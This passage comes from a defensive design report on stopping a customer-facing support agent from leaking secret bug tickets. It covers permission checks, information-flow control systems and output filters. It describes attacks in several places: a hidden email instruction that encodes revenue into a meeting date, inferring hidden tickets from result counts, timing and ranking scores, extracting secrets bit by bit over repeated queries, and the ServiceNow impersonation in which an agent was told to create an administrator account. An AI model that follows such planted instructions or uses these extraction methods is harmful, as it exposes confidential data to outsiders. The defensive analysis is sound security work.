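That leaves the customer's permissions, which are the right ones if she is the only person who will see the reply. Using them takes more work because trackers mostly have accounts for employees, so Larkfield would have to define what a customer may read before the search could enforce it.

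### Everyone who will see the reply

Some conversations have more than one reader. Suppose the customer copies in a consultant from another company, who may read the 500 approved tickets but not the three she filed. The agent's permissions then follow from a short argument:

1. A model may repeat, paraphrase or hint at anything in its input.
2. Anyone who sees the reply may therefore learn something from any document in the input.
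3. So a document should enter the input only if everyone who will see the output may read it.

Under the participant-aware rule, if R(*p*) is the set of tickets that person *p* may read, and the reply goes to people *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the agent may search only the tickets that all of them may read, R(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ R(*p*ₙ). Here, those are the 500 approved tickets. Adding a reader never enlarges the set, so the agent gains no tickets when a Larkfield engineer who can read all 20,000 joins the chat.

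Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue for this rule with an email example. Alice asks her AI assistant to draft a reply to Bob. Bob's message contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and suggest a meeting on the day of the month that matches the figure in millions. The revenue is $7 million, so the draft proposes 7 May. The draft looks ordinary to Alice, so she sends it. A filter for financial figures would find none in it.

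The assistant can't reliably reject Bob's instruction based on its content either, because Alice's manager might have a good reason to ask for the same figure. The two requests differ in who receives the answer. Under the participant-aware rule, the assistant would never have retrieved the revenue, because Bob isn't allowed to read it.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that only a fixed permission check can reliably prevent such leaks, and that filters and special training merely make them less likely. Their reasoning about the model is convincing, because a model can't disclose a ticket it never received. But the check depends on correct permissions, and they acknowledge that permissions change and can be wrong. A mislabelled ticket would pass the check every time. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 studies of defences for systems that retrieve documents.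 They found that claims of zero leakage almost always rested on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission data.

The rule also applies to each document separately, so it doesn't stop a customer from combining several tickets she is allowed to read and working out which component has a flaw.

This approach also makes the assistant less useful, because it can use very little internal material when Alice writes to someone outside the company. Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if Alice reviews each draft. The assistant may then ask for her consent before using a document that Bob can't read. An assistant that sends messages without review must leave the document out. Larkfield's agent replies without review, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

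### Filtering before or after ranking

The search can apply the rule before or after it ranks the tickets. The order matters when secret tickets are among the best matches, for example when the search returns five tickets and three of the five that best match the customer's question are secret.

| Rank with no permission check | Ticket | Filter after ranking | Filter before ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
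| 1 | Long sheet name overruns memory (secret) | Removed | Not searched |
| 2 | Crash when a chart has no data | Returned | Returned |
| 3 | Second report of the sheet-name crash (secret) | Removed | Not searched |
| 4 | Sheet-name overrun also affects page index (secret) | Removed | Not searched |
| 5 | Sheet name cut off in page heading | Returned | Returned |
| 6 | Converter ignores hidden sheet setting | Not reached | Returned |
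| 7 | Crash on password-protected workbooks | Not reached | Returned |
| 8 | Long delay when opening large workbooks | Not reached | Returned |

If the filter works, neither method gives the model a secret ticket. But if the customer's workbook has a password and ticket 7 explains her crash, only filtering early retrieves that ticket.

Filtering after retrieval removes more of the results as the share of permitted tickets shrinks. If customers may read 500 of 20,000 tickets and relevance is unrelated to permission, the filter would remove all five results about 88 percent of the time (0.975⁵). Fetching 25 candidates instead of five would still leave nothing in about 53 percent of searches.

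Arceo and Narsing measured this with recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the results. They fetched five times as many passages as they needed, then filtered them by permission. With a collection of 100 passages, the top five results included everything relevant. Recall fell to 10 percent with 1,000 passages and to 0.2 percent with 50,000. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that check permissions during the search, which avoid this loss.

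An early permission filter can help a search find more relevant facts than it would with no permission check. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026, a different Liu from the survey's) tested assistants that remember conversations with several people. Checking permissions first raised recall in the top five results by 30 percentage points, because forbidden facts about other people no longer took up places.

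A list shortened by a late filter can also reveal that tickets are hidden. If most searches return five tickets and this one returns two, an attacker can infer that three hidden tickets match. They could ask the agent to list every result for "long sheet name", "long file name" and "long formula", and the shortest list would point to the component with the secret flaw. With an early filter, the secret tickets don't affect the length of the list.

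Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that late filtering can leak far more than the number of results. They attacked three widely used databases as a legitimate user with limited permissions:

- **PostgreSQL** took slightly longer over a query that matched a hidden record than over one that matched nothing. By asking which half of a range contained a hidden value, and halving the range each time, they could reconstruct whole records. Twenty such questions are enough to find one value among a million.
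- **Elasticsearch and OpenSearch** rank documents partly by how common each word is in the whole collection, including documents the user can't see. The scores of visible documents therefore gave away words in hidden ones, and in some cases the approximate text.

A customer using the chat would struggle to do this because the agent writes the queries and its reply time varies by seconds. The attack is more realistic if Larkfield also offers customers a search page that uses the same index. An earlier team attacked GitHub's search using its ranking scores, and Espiritu and Cash found no evidence that GitHub had fixed the problem.

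Liu points out that filtering early doesn't entirely solve the scoring problem, because the word counts may still include the hidden documents. Each audience would need its own counts, which in practice means its own index.

Liu and colleagues also favour early checks in their survey. They cite an experiment by Namboothiri in which checking permissions only after fetching exposed forbidden material in 86.1 percent of queries. That figure probably includes material that left the database before the check, since a working late filter would still keep it from the model. In another study they cite, enforcing permissions inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. A difference of two queries is weak evidence of how much the change helps.

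### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Arceo and Narsing tested attribute-based access control, which compares facts about the person, such as their team or project, with facts attached to the document. The system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Nearly all of their 300 questions about another group's documents retrieved forbidden material without this check, and none did with it.

They also tried 90 prompt injections, including false claims of authority and fake debugging requests. Between 62 and 80 percent of these retrieved forbidden documents without the check, and again none did with it. The wording of an attack made no difference because the check does not use the wording.

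The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent confirming the user's identity with a login server. The language model took three to seven seconds to reply, so a customer wouldn't notice the delay.

It also matters where the check runs, because someone who controls the software that runs it can skip it. In tests, the check worked equally well whether the agent ran in the user's own software or on the company's server. Moving the whole process to the server added about three seconds per reply in the experiment. Larkfield should accept that delay if the alternative is to rely on code in the customer's browser.

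The absence of leaks is expected, since the experiment applied a fixed comparison to 300 correctly labeled documents. It shows that software can apply the rule with little overhead and that prompt injection doesn't get around it. The experiment did not test a tracker in which engineers have forgotten some labels. Arceo and Narsing work at Red Hat and tested open-source software that implements their own design.

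ARBITER uses a language model to decide who should have access. The model uses a description of each role to identify which roles could reasonably ask the question, then compares them with the user's role. It checks the finished answer in a similar way. This could save a company from labelling every document and updating the labels whenever roles change.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that uses a language model to decide which questions to allow for each role. The test used 603 spells from Dungeons & Dragons, where each type of character may use only certain spells. The system should have blocked 261 of the 389 questions written for the test and allowed the other 128. The best of four small open models made the right decision 85 percent of the time. An ordinary filter that matched roles to labels scored 91 percent with the same model writing the answers.

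The difference is larger for letting forbidden questions through, the error that matters most here. The published error rates imply that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261, while the ordinary filter let through about five. Each wrongly blocked more than 30 of the 128 permitted questions.

Even the ordinary filter's score understates how well it would protect a secret ticket. In some of its failures, the filter withheld the document, but the model already knew the game and answered from memory. A model couldn't do this with an unpublished Larkfield flaw unless Larkfield had trained it on the ticket.

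Today's models would probably beat the small ones in this test, but a better model won't fix one weakness of judging the question. Larkfield's customer asks something that any customer may ask, so a filter that judges only her question should let it through, even though the ticket that answers it is forbidden. Liu and colleagues report a related problem with another confidentiality filter. It caught only 74 percent of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about, and customers who stumble on a secret flaw can't name it either.

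ARBITER's 85 percent can't be compared directly with Arceo and Narsing's zero leaks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works for *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found no shared test for comparing defences, so each team sets its own conditions. The comparison between ARBITER and the ordinary filter is more informative because both were tested on the same questions. It supports leaving access decisions to fixed rules and using a language model, at most, to suggest labels for people to check.

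### Old copies, memory and trained models

A permission check can give the wrong answer if it uses an old copy of the permissions. Many systems copy tickets into a search index, split them into passages and attach the ticket's access label to each passage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a change of permission then has to reach every passage. If a Larkfield engineer realises that a crash is dangerous and restricts its ticket at ten in the morning, but the index doesn't update until midnight, customers' searches could still find the ticket for 14 hours.

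Larkfield can reduce this risk by filtering early with the copied labels, then checking the few remaining results against the live tracker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a similar combination of early and late filtering, with a separate store for the most sensitive documents, and describes late filtering alone as insufficient.

The index must also contain the information it filters on. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of withdrawn records in agents' memory, notes that a filter at the store works only if the store makes a record's withdrawn status available. Similarly, if Larkfield's export copies a ticket's text without its security field, no index setting can filter tickets by that field.

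Saved answers create a similar problem. To save money, a company may store the agent's reply to a common question and reuse it. If the customer asks about the sheet-name crash after an engineer has, she could receive the engineer's saved answer, which was based on the secret ticket. Larkfield should reuse an answer only for people allowed to read every ticket it was based on, and delete the answer when any of those tickets becomes secret.

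The agent's memory needs the same permission checks. Arceo and Narsing warn that long conversations accumulate material without a new check at each turn. A ticket that was safe to retrieve earlier may become confidential during the chat.

Liu applies the participant-aware rule to memory. Each remembered item carries a list of the people present when the assistant learned it. If the assistant summarises several items, only people on every item's list may see the summary. The system checks again before every call to the model, and if it can't identify someone in the conversation, it uses only public items.

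Across 10,000 invented conversation histories, none of the model's 200,000 inputs contained a forbidden item. When the assistant searched its memory by relevance alone, 82 percent of inputs did. As in Arceo and Narsing's experiment, the result depends on labeling items and identifying the people present correctly.

Permissions are hardest to change after a company has fine-tuned a model on its tickets, which means training it further on them. The model can then reveal what it learned, even in new words, without any search. Bhatt and colleagues extend their rule to this case by allowing a person to use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data.

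If Larkfield fine-tuned a model on all 20,000 tickets, only the few employees who can read every secret ticket could use it. To serve all employees, the company would have to train the model only on text that every one of them may read. Bhatt and colleagues describe a method for finding groups of people and documents that make a useful compromise, and Microsoft uses an early version in its Copilot Tuning product. Larkfield's case is simpler because it already knows that the support agent serves customers, so it can train the agent's model only on text that every customer may read.

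Even that text can become sensitive later. A company can remove a ticket from a search index in minutes, but it has to retrain or replace a model trained on that ticket. Retrieval is therefore safer than training as a way to give an agent information about bugs, whose status changes from week to week.

### Proving who is asking

A permission check also depends on identifying the reader correctly. If an attacker passes as one of Larkfield's engineers, the system gives him that engineer's permissions and lets him retrieve whatever the engineer could.

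ServiceNow, whose software companies use to handle IT and support requests, had a flaw of this kind. AppOmni, a security company, reported it in October 2025. An attacker needed only the email address of someone with an account:

1. ServiceNow had given all its customers' systems the same built-in password for outside programs that connect to its AI agents. Anyone who learned it could connect to any of those systems.
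2. A program with that password could name a user by email address. ServiceNow's software then treated its messages as that user's, without asking for the user's own password or a second proof of identity.
3. Those messages could start an AI agent with the user's permissions. AppOmni's researcher posed as an administrator and had an agent create a new administrator account for him.

The agent asked the impostor for confirmation before creating the account. He couldn't see the question because replies went to an address he didn't control, so he waited a few seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed.

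MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, rates it 9.3 out of 10 for severity. ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts within a week of the report, and the record appeared on 12 January 2026. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told customers it knew of no attacks using the flaw.

The same mistake in Larkfield's chat could be worse for secret tickets in one respect, because the attacker would see the replies. An email address is easy to find, so knowing one doesn't prove identity. AppOmni recommends a second proof of identity whenever a system links an outside user to an account. It adds that changing the setting in ServiceNow isn't enough, because the program that links the accounts must also carry out the check.

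Larkfield's customer-facing agent should search only what customers may read, even if the user proves that they are an engineer. Engineers can use a different tool for everything else. An attacker who impersonated an engineer to the customer-facing agent would then not get secret tickets from it.

### What current products let administrators restrict

Larkfield can already set such a ceiling in Jira by leaving the agent's service account out of the security level for secret tickets. This would take minutes and would hide every correctly labelled secret ticket from the agent. But the agent could still read unlabelled tickets, and the ceiling would be the same for every customer.

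Fin has settings for tools, ticket fields and identity checks, but the company still has to decide which tickets each customer may see. If it only turns on identity checks, the agent can still show a secret ticket to a verified customer.

AppOmni recommends that ServiceNow administrators require a second proof of identity, make new agents wait for approval, and look for agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days. These measures control which agents run and who can reach them, but the company must separately limit which records each agent may read.

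AppOmni's researcher told The Stack that companies also have limited control over the agents that vendors supply, and must rely on the vendor to fix flaws in them. AppOmni benefits from this concern because it sells a product to protect ServiceNow's agents, but ServiceNow did make an unsafe choice for all its customers when it used the shared password.

### A separate list of known issues

The strictest design removes the agent's access to the tracker and gives it a separate list of known issues that employees write for customers. An entry might read: "Version 6.2 can crash on a workbook that contains an empty chart. Version 6.3 fixes this. Until you update, delete the chart." The entry gives the symptom, the affected versions, a workaround and the status, without the engineers' comments or a link to the ticket.

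The list should have its own database and login, and the agent's server shouldn't hold a password for the tracker. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes separate indexes as an established alternative to filtering by labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates physical separation as strong protection for the most sensitive documents, but warns that copies multiply when many groups need different collections. Larkfield needs only one extra collection, because every customer may read every entry.

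This makes several of the earlier problems much smaller. The permitted set is always the whole list, no matter who joins the conversation. The search has no secret tickets to filter out, so neither the number of results nor their scores can reveal one. An attacker who impersonates an engineer gets the same list as everyone else. Prompt injection can still make the agent give a bad answer, but it can't make the agent fetch a ticket from a database it can't reach.

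The remaining risk is that an employee reveals too much in an entry, for example by describing a workaround that shows how to trigger the flaw. Someone who knows which flaws are secret should therefore check new entries.

Larkfield can still let the agent report new bugs by giving it a form that adds tickets to the tracker but returns only a reference number. Engineers would receive the customer's crash report, but the agent couldn't later search for the report or the engineers' comments.

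The clearest drawback is that the agent recognises fewer known bugs. The list has no entry for the customer's crash, so the agent can't tell her that Larkfield knows about it. It collects her workbook and passes the case to an employee, and she may wait hours for an answer that an agent with tracker access could have given in seconds. The same happens to customers with harmless bugs that nobody has added to the list.

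How often this happens depends on how much customers' questions concentrate on a few bugs. Suppose Larkfield receives 1,000 questions about faults each month. If the agent could answer 700 of them from the full tracker and 80 percent of those 700 from the 500-entry list, the list would cover 560. Employees would have to answer the other 140, which would take 35 extra hours a month at 15 minutes each.

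Writing the first 500 entries on the list would also take about 83 hours, at ten minutes each. If 25 entries needed adding or changing each week, upkeep would take a little over four hours a week. Larkfield could replace these guesses with real figures by testing a draft list against last month's support questions before it disconnects the tracker.

Larkfield can reasonably spend roughly 50 hours a month to keep 200 unpatched flaws out of a public chat. That time would be harder to justify for a company whose tracker holds few security tickets and whose customers mostly report rare bugs. Such a company might prefer to search approved tickets in the tracker with an early filter, and accept that a wrong label or a stale index could expose a secret.

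Larkfield can recover some of the lost speed by giving its support staff an internal assistant that searches the tracker with each employee's own permissions. The employee can read the assistant's explanation of the crash and write to the customer. The assistant shouldn't draft that message from the same tickets, because the customer would read it and the participant-aware rule would therefore apply to her too.

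## If the agent has read a secret ticket, can its reply still be kept safe?

With a separate list of known issues, Larkfield learns that a customer has run into a secret flaw only when an employee gets to her case. The company might want to know sooner because, although her crash is probably an accident, someone may have sent her a workbook built to exploit the flaw. In that case, the engineers would want her file immediately and might release the fix early. A program can spot the match at once only if it compares her report with all 200 secret tickets.

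That is the best reason to let an AI system read them. If the same system also writes to the customer, Larkfield needs a way to prevent the replies from revealing what the system has read.

### Tracking secrecy from the ticket to the reply

Information-flow control means tracking the secrecy of data through a program and blocking outputs derived from data the recipient may not see. Computer scientists worked it out for ordinary software in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it to AI agents at Microsoft. At Larkfield it would work like this:

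1. **Label the inputs.** Every piece of data carries a list of the people who may read it. The customer's message lists her and all Larkfield staff. The secret ticket lists only the security team.
2. **Combine the labels.** Anything made from several sources gets the strictest label among them, so only people on every source's list may read it. Nobody can tell which parts of its input a model used, so the whole reply inherits the combined label. Here, that leaves the security team.
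3. **Check before sending.** Ordinary software compares the label with the recipients. The customer isn't on the list, so the software blocks the reply.

The participant-aware rule uses the same logic before retrieval, whereas this check comes after it.

Microsoft already applies the second step to documents. Since July 2026, files that its Copilot assistant generates have inherited the highest sensitivity label in the data it used, according to Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026).

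The check doesn't depend on the reply's wording, so it blocks paraphrases of the secret, but it also blocks harmless replies. Once the agent has read the secret ticket, it can't even send "Thank you, we're looking into it", because that reply inherits the ticket's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, known as label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking the labels becomes pointless.

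FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, reduces this problem by hiding text from the model that plans the agent's actions. It can store a restricted search result under a name, such as "ticket 1", and show the model only the name. The model can then attach "ticket 1" to an alert for the security team without reading it. The alert passes the check because the team is allowed to read the ticket, and the model can still write freely to the customer because it hasn't seen the ticket's contents. If the model needs something from the hidden text, it can query a second, isolated model that reads the text but can't use tools.

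### What FIDES and CaMeL cost in completed tasks

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the two models more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds checks on the agent's plan, explains the original design. The planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. An isolated model then extracts values from outside data. Each value carries a tag recording where it came from and who may read it, and a policy check uses these tags to decide whether to allow each tool call.

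Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack software, with prompt injections hidden in the data. When the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
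|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise prevent, but FIDES's completion rate was still 16 to 46 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

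CaMeL's checks also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. Turning the checks on cut the completion rate from 67 percent with one model and 71 percent with the other to 37.5 percent with both. With the checks on, every attack failed in the runs that finished. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margin of error is about 27 percentage points. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a similar drop for FIDES's rules, from 83.7 percent with AgentDojo's own defence alone to 33.2 percent.

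Larkfield's agent would probably lose less than the benchmark agents, which constantly move data from one place to another. A support agent would be blocked only in conversations where it had read a secret ticket, but those include the conversations with customers who have run into a secret flaw and most need an answer.

### Stopping planted instructions is not the same as keeping a secret

*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that handle a series of requests, defines two properties that information-flow control can protect. Confidentiality means that secret data doesn't reach people who may not see it. Integrity means that untrustworthy data doesn't influence actions that require trustworthy input. Integrity checks stop planted instructions, and most of the benchmark results measure how well they do this. But these checks wouldn't stop Larkfield's agent from revealing a secret in reply to an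 honest question, because an honest question contains no planted instruction.

FIDES and CaMeL also track confidentiality, but both systems trust the user, so attacks typed by the user are out of scope (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). That trust makes sense for an employee's own assistant, but in a support chat the user is the outsider.

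Larkfield would therefore have to change two defaults. First, it would have to make FIDES check replies to the user, which it doesn't do by default, although Costa and colleagues note that it could. Second, it would have to treat customers' messages as untrusted. The policy that Kolluri and colleagues use lets data leave if all its recipients are allowed to read it *or* if the request came from a trusted source, so if the system trusted the customer, "send me that ticket" would be enough to release it.

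Even with those changes, FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, not what someone can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent tells customers "I've passed this to an engineer" when their crash matches a secret ticket and asks for more details when it doesn't. Neither message contains anything from the ticket, but an attacker can tell from which one they get whether there was a match. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret.

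Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps in CaMeL. CaMeL marks a value as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes the value, but not if the program skips that step. The unchanged value then reveals the secret but is not marked as secret. CaMeL also retries after a blocked attempt, outside the part of the system that tracks secrets. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it one bit at a time.

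Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents that closes these gaps. A computer-checked proof shows that changing a secret can't change what an outsider sees, except for whether the program finishes, as long as the labels and the checks on tools are correct. An agent written in LLMbda completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. This is the most encouraging evidence that strict tracking need not halve an agent's usefulness, although the attacks tested whether the agent would follow planted instructions, not whether it would leak secrets.

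*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FLOWSEAL, a defence designed specifically to protect secrets. The attackers it considers make ordinary-looking requests, such as asking the agent to help with a shared document, rather than planting commands. Software outside the agent tracks which protected records the agent has read and intercepts every outgoing message. It then gives the records and the draft to a separate model, which returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. Across the tests, between 0 and 3.3 percent of sensitive items leaked. The agent completed 72.4 percent of its legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9 percent under the best defence based on instructions alone.

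FLOWSEAL reduces the agent's usefulness much less than FIDES does, because it lets harmless replies through after the agent has read a secret. But its guarantee holds only when the checking model is correct. The legitimate tasks were also easier than Larkfield's because they didn't call for sensitive information, whereas the secret ticket is the best answer to the customer's question.

### Answers from a fixed list

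A vendor can limit what a model can say instead of relying on its judgement. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), an isolated model reads untrusted text and can return only numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from an approved list, none of which can carry an instruction. In one example, the model reads bug reports and passes on the file name and line number of a fault. This protects the agent from planted instructions, but the file name and line number of an unpatched vulnerability are a large part of the secret.

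The list of allowed values has to be very short to protect secrets as well. At Larkfield, an isolated model could compare the customer's crash report with the secret tickets and return one of four values. Ordinary software would reject anything else, and the agent that writes to the customer would see only the value.

| Value | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| No match | Searches the list of known issues |
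| Unclear | Asks for the workbook |
| Match | Passes the case to an engineer |
| Urgent match | Alerts the security engineer on duty |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer with *k* possible values reveals at most log₂ *k* bits on average, so one with four possible values reveals at most two bits. It can also multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most *k*. If the flaw were equally likely to be in any of the converter's 64 components, a blind guess would be right one time in 64. After one answer with four possible values, the attacker could be right at most one time in 16.

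This limit holds even if a planted instruction takes over the isolated model. The attacker could then decide what each value means, for example by making the model return "unclear" if the flaw is in the first 16 components, but couldn't make it return a fifth value. *L3M* (2026) gives the general principle that an agent can't reveal more about a secret than it has taken in. If the agent receives two bits about a ticket, even a ten-page reply reveals at most two bits.

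FIDES can support a design like this because its labels can record that a value is only a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list. A policy can then release such values and hold back free text. Costa and colleagues didn't include this feature in their benchmark tests, so their results don't show how well it works.

Even a small amount of information can be valuable to an attacker. A "no match" reply reveals very little, but a rare "match" can reveal more than two bits by itself. It would confirm that the crash involves a secret flaw and is worth weeks of work.

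Repeated questions add up. With four values, *n* answers can reveal up to 2*n* bits:

| Answers obtained | Upper limit | What would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 bits | Which of 64 components has the flaw |
| 15 | 30 bits | The component and the exact length at which a sheet name overruns the memory |
| 700 | 1,400 bits | 175 characters of text, enough to describe the trigger |
| 40,000 | 80,000 bits | A demonstration file of 10 kilobytes |

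Someone sending 20 messages a day could collect the 700 answers in the five weeks before the fix. Real attackers would usually need more questions than the table shows, because matching its figures would require making the isolated model encode the ticket perfectly. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that the number of questions needed in several kinds of attack on language models is inversely proportional to the information in each answer, so halving what each answer reveals doubles the number of questions an attacker needs.

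If Larkfield allowed each customer three comparisons a week, one account could collect 15 answers before the release. That limit would protect the demonstration file and a full description of the trigger, but not the name of the component. An attacker with ten accounts could collect 150 answers.

Limits should therefore apply to each secret as well as to each person asking. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a "leakage ledger", which records how far private material has moved an answer from what the system would have written without it. When the total reaches a set budget, the private material stops influencing the answer. Budgets for separate answers about the same material add up, so Larkfield would need one running total per ticket across all customers.

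That would be hard to operate because every crash report is compared with every secret ticket, and even a "no match" result reveals something about each ticket. If Larkfield counted two bits per comparison, a budget of 100 bits would run out after 50 questions, and an attacker could use it up on purpose.

A budget for free text also protects less than a fixed list of the same capacity. Yuan and colleagues calculate that a budget of 4 nats (about 5.8 bits) could still give an attacker up to a 34 percent chance of guessing a six-digit code. The budget limits only the average leak, so a system can stay within it by usually revealing nothing but occasionally revealing the whole code. A fixed list with the same capacity would have about 55 values, and one answer from it would give the attacker at most a 55-in-a-million chance of guessing the code.

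Larkfield can avoid having to calculate how much a reply leaks by sending the result of the comparison only to its engineers. Every customer who reports a crash that isn't on the list of known issues gets the same acknowledgement, whether or not the crash matches a secret ticket. Because that acknowledgement has only one possible value, it reveals log₂ 1 = 0 bits about the secret tickets. The engineers still get the alert and the workbook, which were the reason for reading the tickets.

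Customers whose reports match a secret ticket don't get a faster explanation from the agent. If engineers called them within an hour while everyone else waited a day, the quick call would reveal the match. Engineers can investigate immediately, but they should contact these customers on the same schedule as any others.

### Checking the finished reply

An output filter checks a finished reply before the system sends it. It is useful even if the agent isn't supposed to read secret tickets, because it can catch a secret detail that someone copied into a wiki page or an old support case without a label. Label tracking would treat that copy as harmless.

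The simplest filters look for fixed patterns, such as ticket numbers, names of internal files or lines of code. They need little computation and would reliably catch a link to a secret ticket or an exact copy of its demonstration code, but they miss paraphrases. If a ticket contains the sentence "sheet names over 1,000 characters overrun the buffer" and the agent writes "try giving your tabs shorter titles", the reply reveals what triggers the bug without repeating any important words from the ticket. A list of forbidden phrases can't cover every way of saying this. Shim and colleagues also reject filters that compare embeddings, because similarity scores are unreliable when a reply is short or rearranges the facts.

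A classifier can assess a reply's meaning rather than its exact words. But if the reply is its only input, it can't determine that advice about shorter titles is dangerous until customers have the fix.

A second model can judge whether a draft reply reveals a secret if it receives the relevant secret tickets along with the draft. Larkfield could find those tickets by using the draft as a search query. FLOWSEAL's judge receives only the protected records and the draft, so a customer can't argue with it directly, and it returns only a one-word verdict, so it can't explain the secret. But if the customer asks "Is it the sheet name?" and the draft says only "Yes", the judge has nothing to compare with the tickets. Larkfield could show it the question too, but an attacker could then use the question to address the judge. It would be safer to make the agent write replies that can be understood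 without the question.

Filters also make mistakes, and leaks are rare. Suppose that five of 10,000 replies leak a secret, and that a filter catches 95 percent of leaks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies. On average, this would happen:

| | Flagged | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 replies that leak | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 9,995 harmless replies | About 100 | About 9,895 |

The filter misses one leak in twenty and raises about 100 false alarms while catching fewer than five leaks. At two minutes each, a reviewer could check all the flagged replies in three and a half hours. Staying attentive would be harder, because about 95 percent of those replies are harmless.

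People who approve AI actions do seem to lose interest. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93 percent of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. This doesn't show how many of the approvals were mistakes. But if Larkfield's reviewer caught 80 percent of the leaks among the flagged replies, the filter and the reviewer together would stop 3.8 of the five leaks.

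Information-flow control can reduce how many approvals an agent has to request. Flowsh, which tracks data through an agent's command line, needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task than a permissive setup that required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can take the labels and rules into account when it plans. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed almost as many tasks.

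A human reviewer at Larkfield would also need permission to read the secret tickets, which rules out most support staff. The company could instead automatically replace every flagged reply with the standard acknowledgement. About 100 customers in 10,000 would then have to wait for an employee instead of getting a useful answer right away, which is a modest drawback.

The 95 percent figure applies to leaks like those in the filter's test set, but an attacker can keep rewording a question until a leaking reply gets through. A visible refusal makes this easier because it shows which questions come close to a secret. The message that replaces a blocked reply should therefore be one that customers also receive for reasons unrelated to secrets.

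### The Copilot failure of early 2026

In February 2026, news sites accurately reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot had summarised emails marked confidential despite a policy meant to prevent it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that organisations can set a data loss prevention policy that excludes emails and files with certain labels from Copilot. A coding error caused Copilot Chat to use labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

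The harm seems to have been limited. Microsoft said in a statement published in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The emails were in the user's own folders. Microsoft's notice appeared on a support dashboard for health service workers in England, and TahawulTech reported that the NHS said no patient information had been exposed.

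The labels and the policy were correct, but a coding error kept the software from applying them in two folders. The separate permission check still worked, so Copilot showed the summaries only to people who could already open the emails. Larkfield's original agent has no such check, so the same error would disclose secrets to customers.

The Office365ITPros article describes a test of the policy after the fix, using a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot withheld the contents but revealed that the email existed by replying that it had found an internal reference it couldn't disclose. If Larkfield's agent answered a question about long sheet names that way, an attacker would learn that there was a secret ticket on the subject.

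### Testing with decoy tickets

Larkfield can run the same kind of test before launch by planting decoy tickets that describe invented flaws in the style of real ones. Each should contain details found nowhere else, such as a crash caused by a turquoise sheet with 37 hidden rows. If those details appear in a reply, the company has found a leak without exposing a real flaw.

The decoys should be everywhere real secrets end up, so some should lack a label and some should be copied into old support cases. Testers can begin with honest questions that a decoy would answer well, because these can cause a leak without any attack. They should then try to extract the decoys over many conversations, adapting to each reply as an attacker would.

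Existing research offers little help with this last kind of test. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 studies of attacks involved goals that span many questions, such as gradually recovering unknown documents, but only two of 56 studies of defences and one of 15 evaluations focused on such goals. A vendor that buys a ready-made test should check that it covers attacks spread over many questions.

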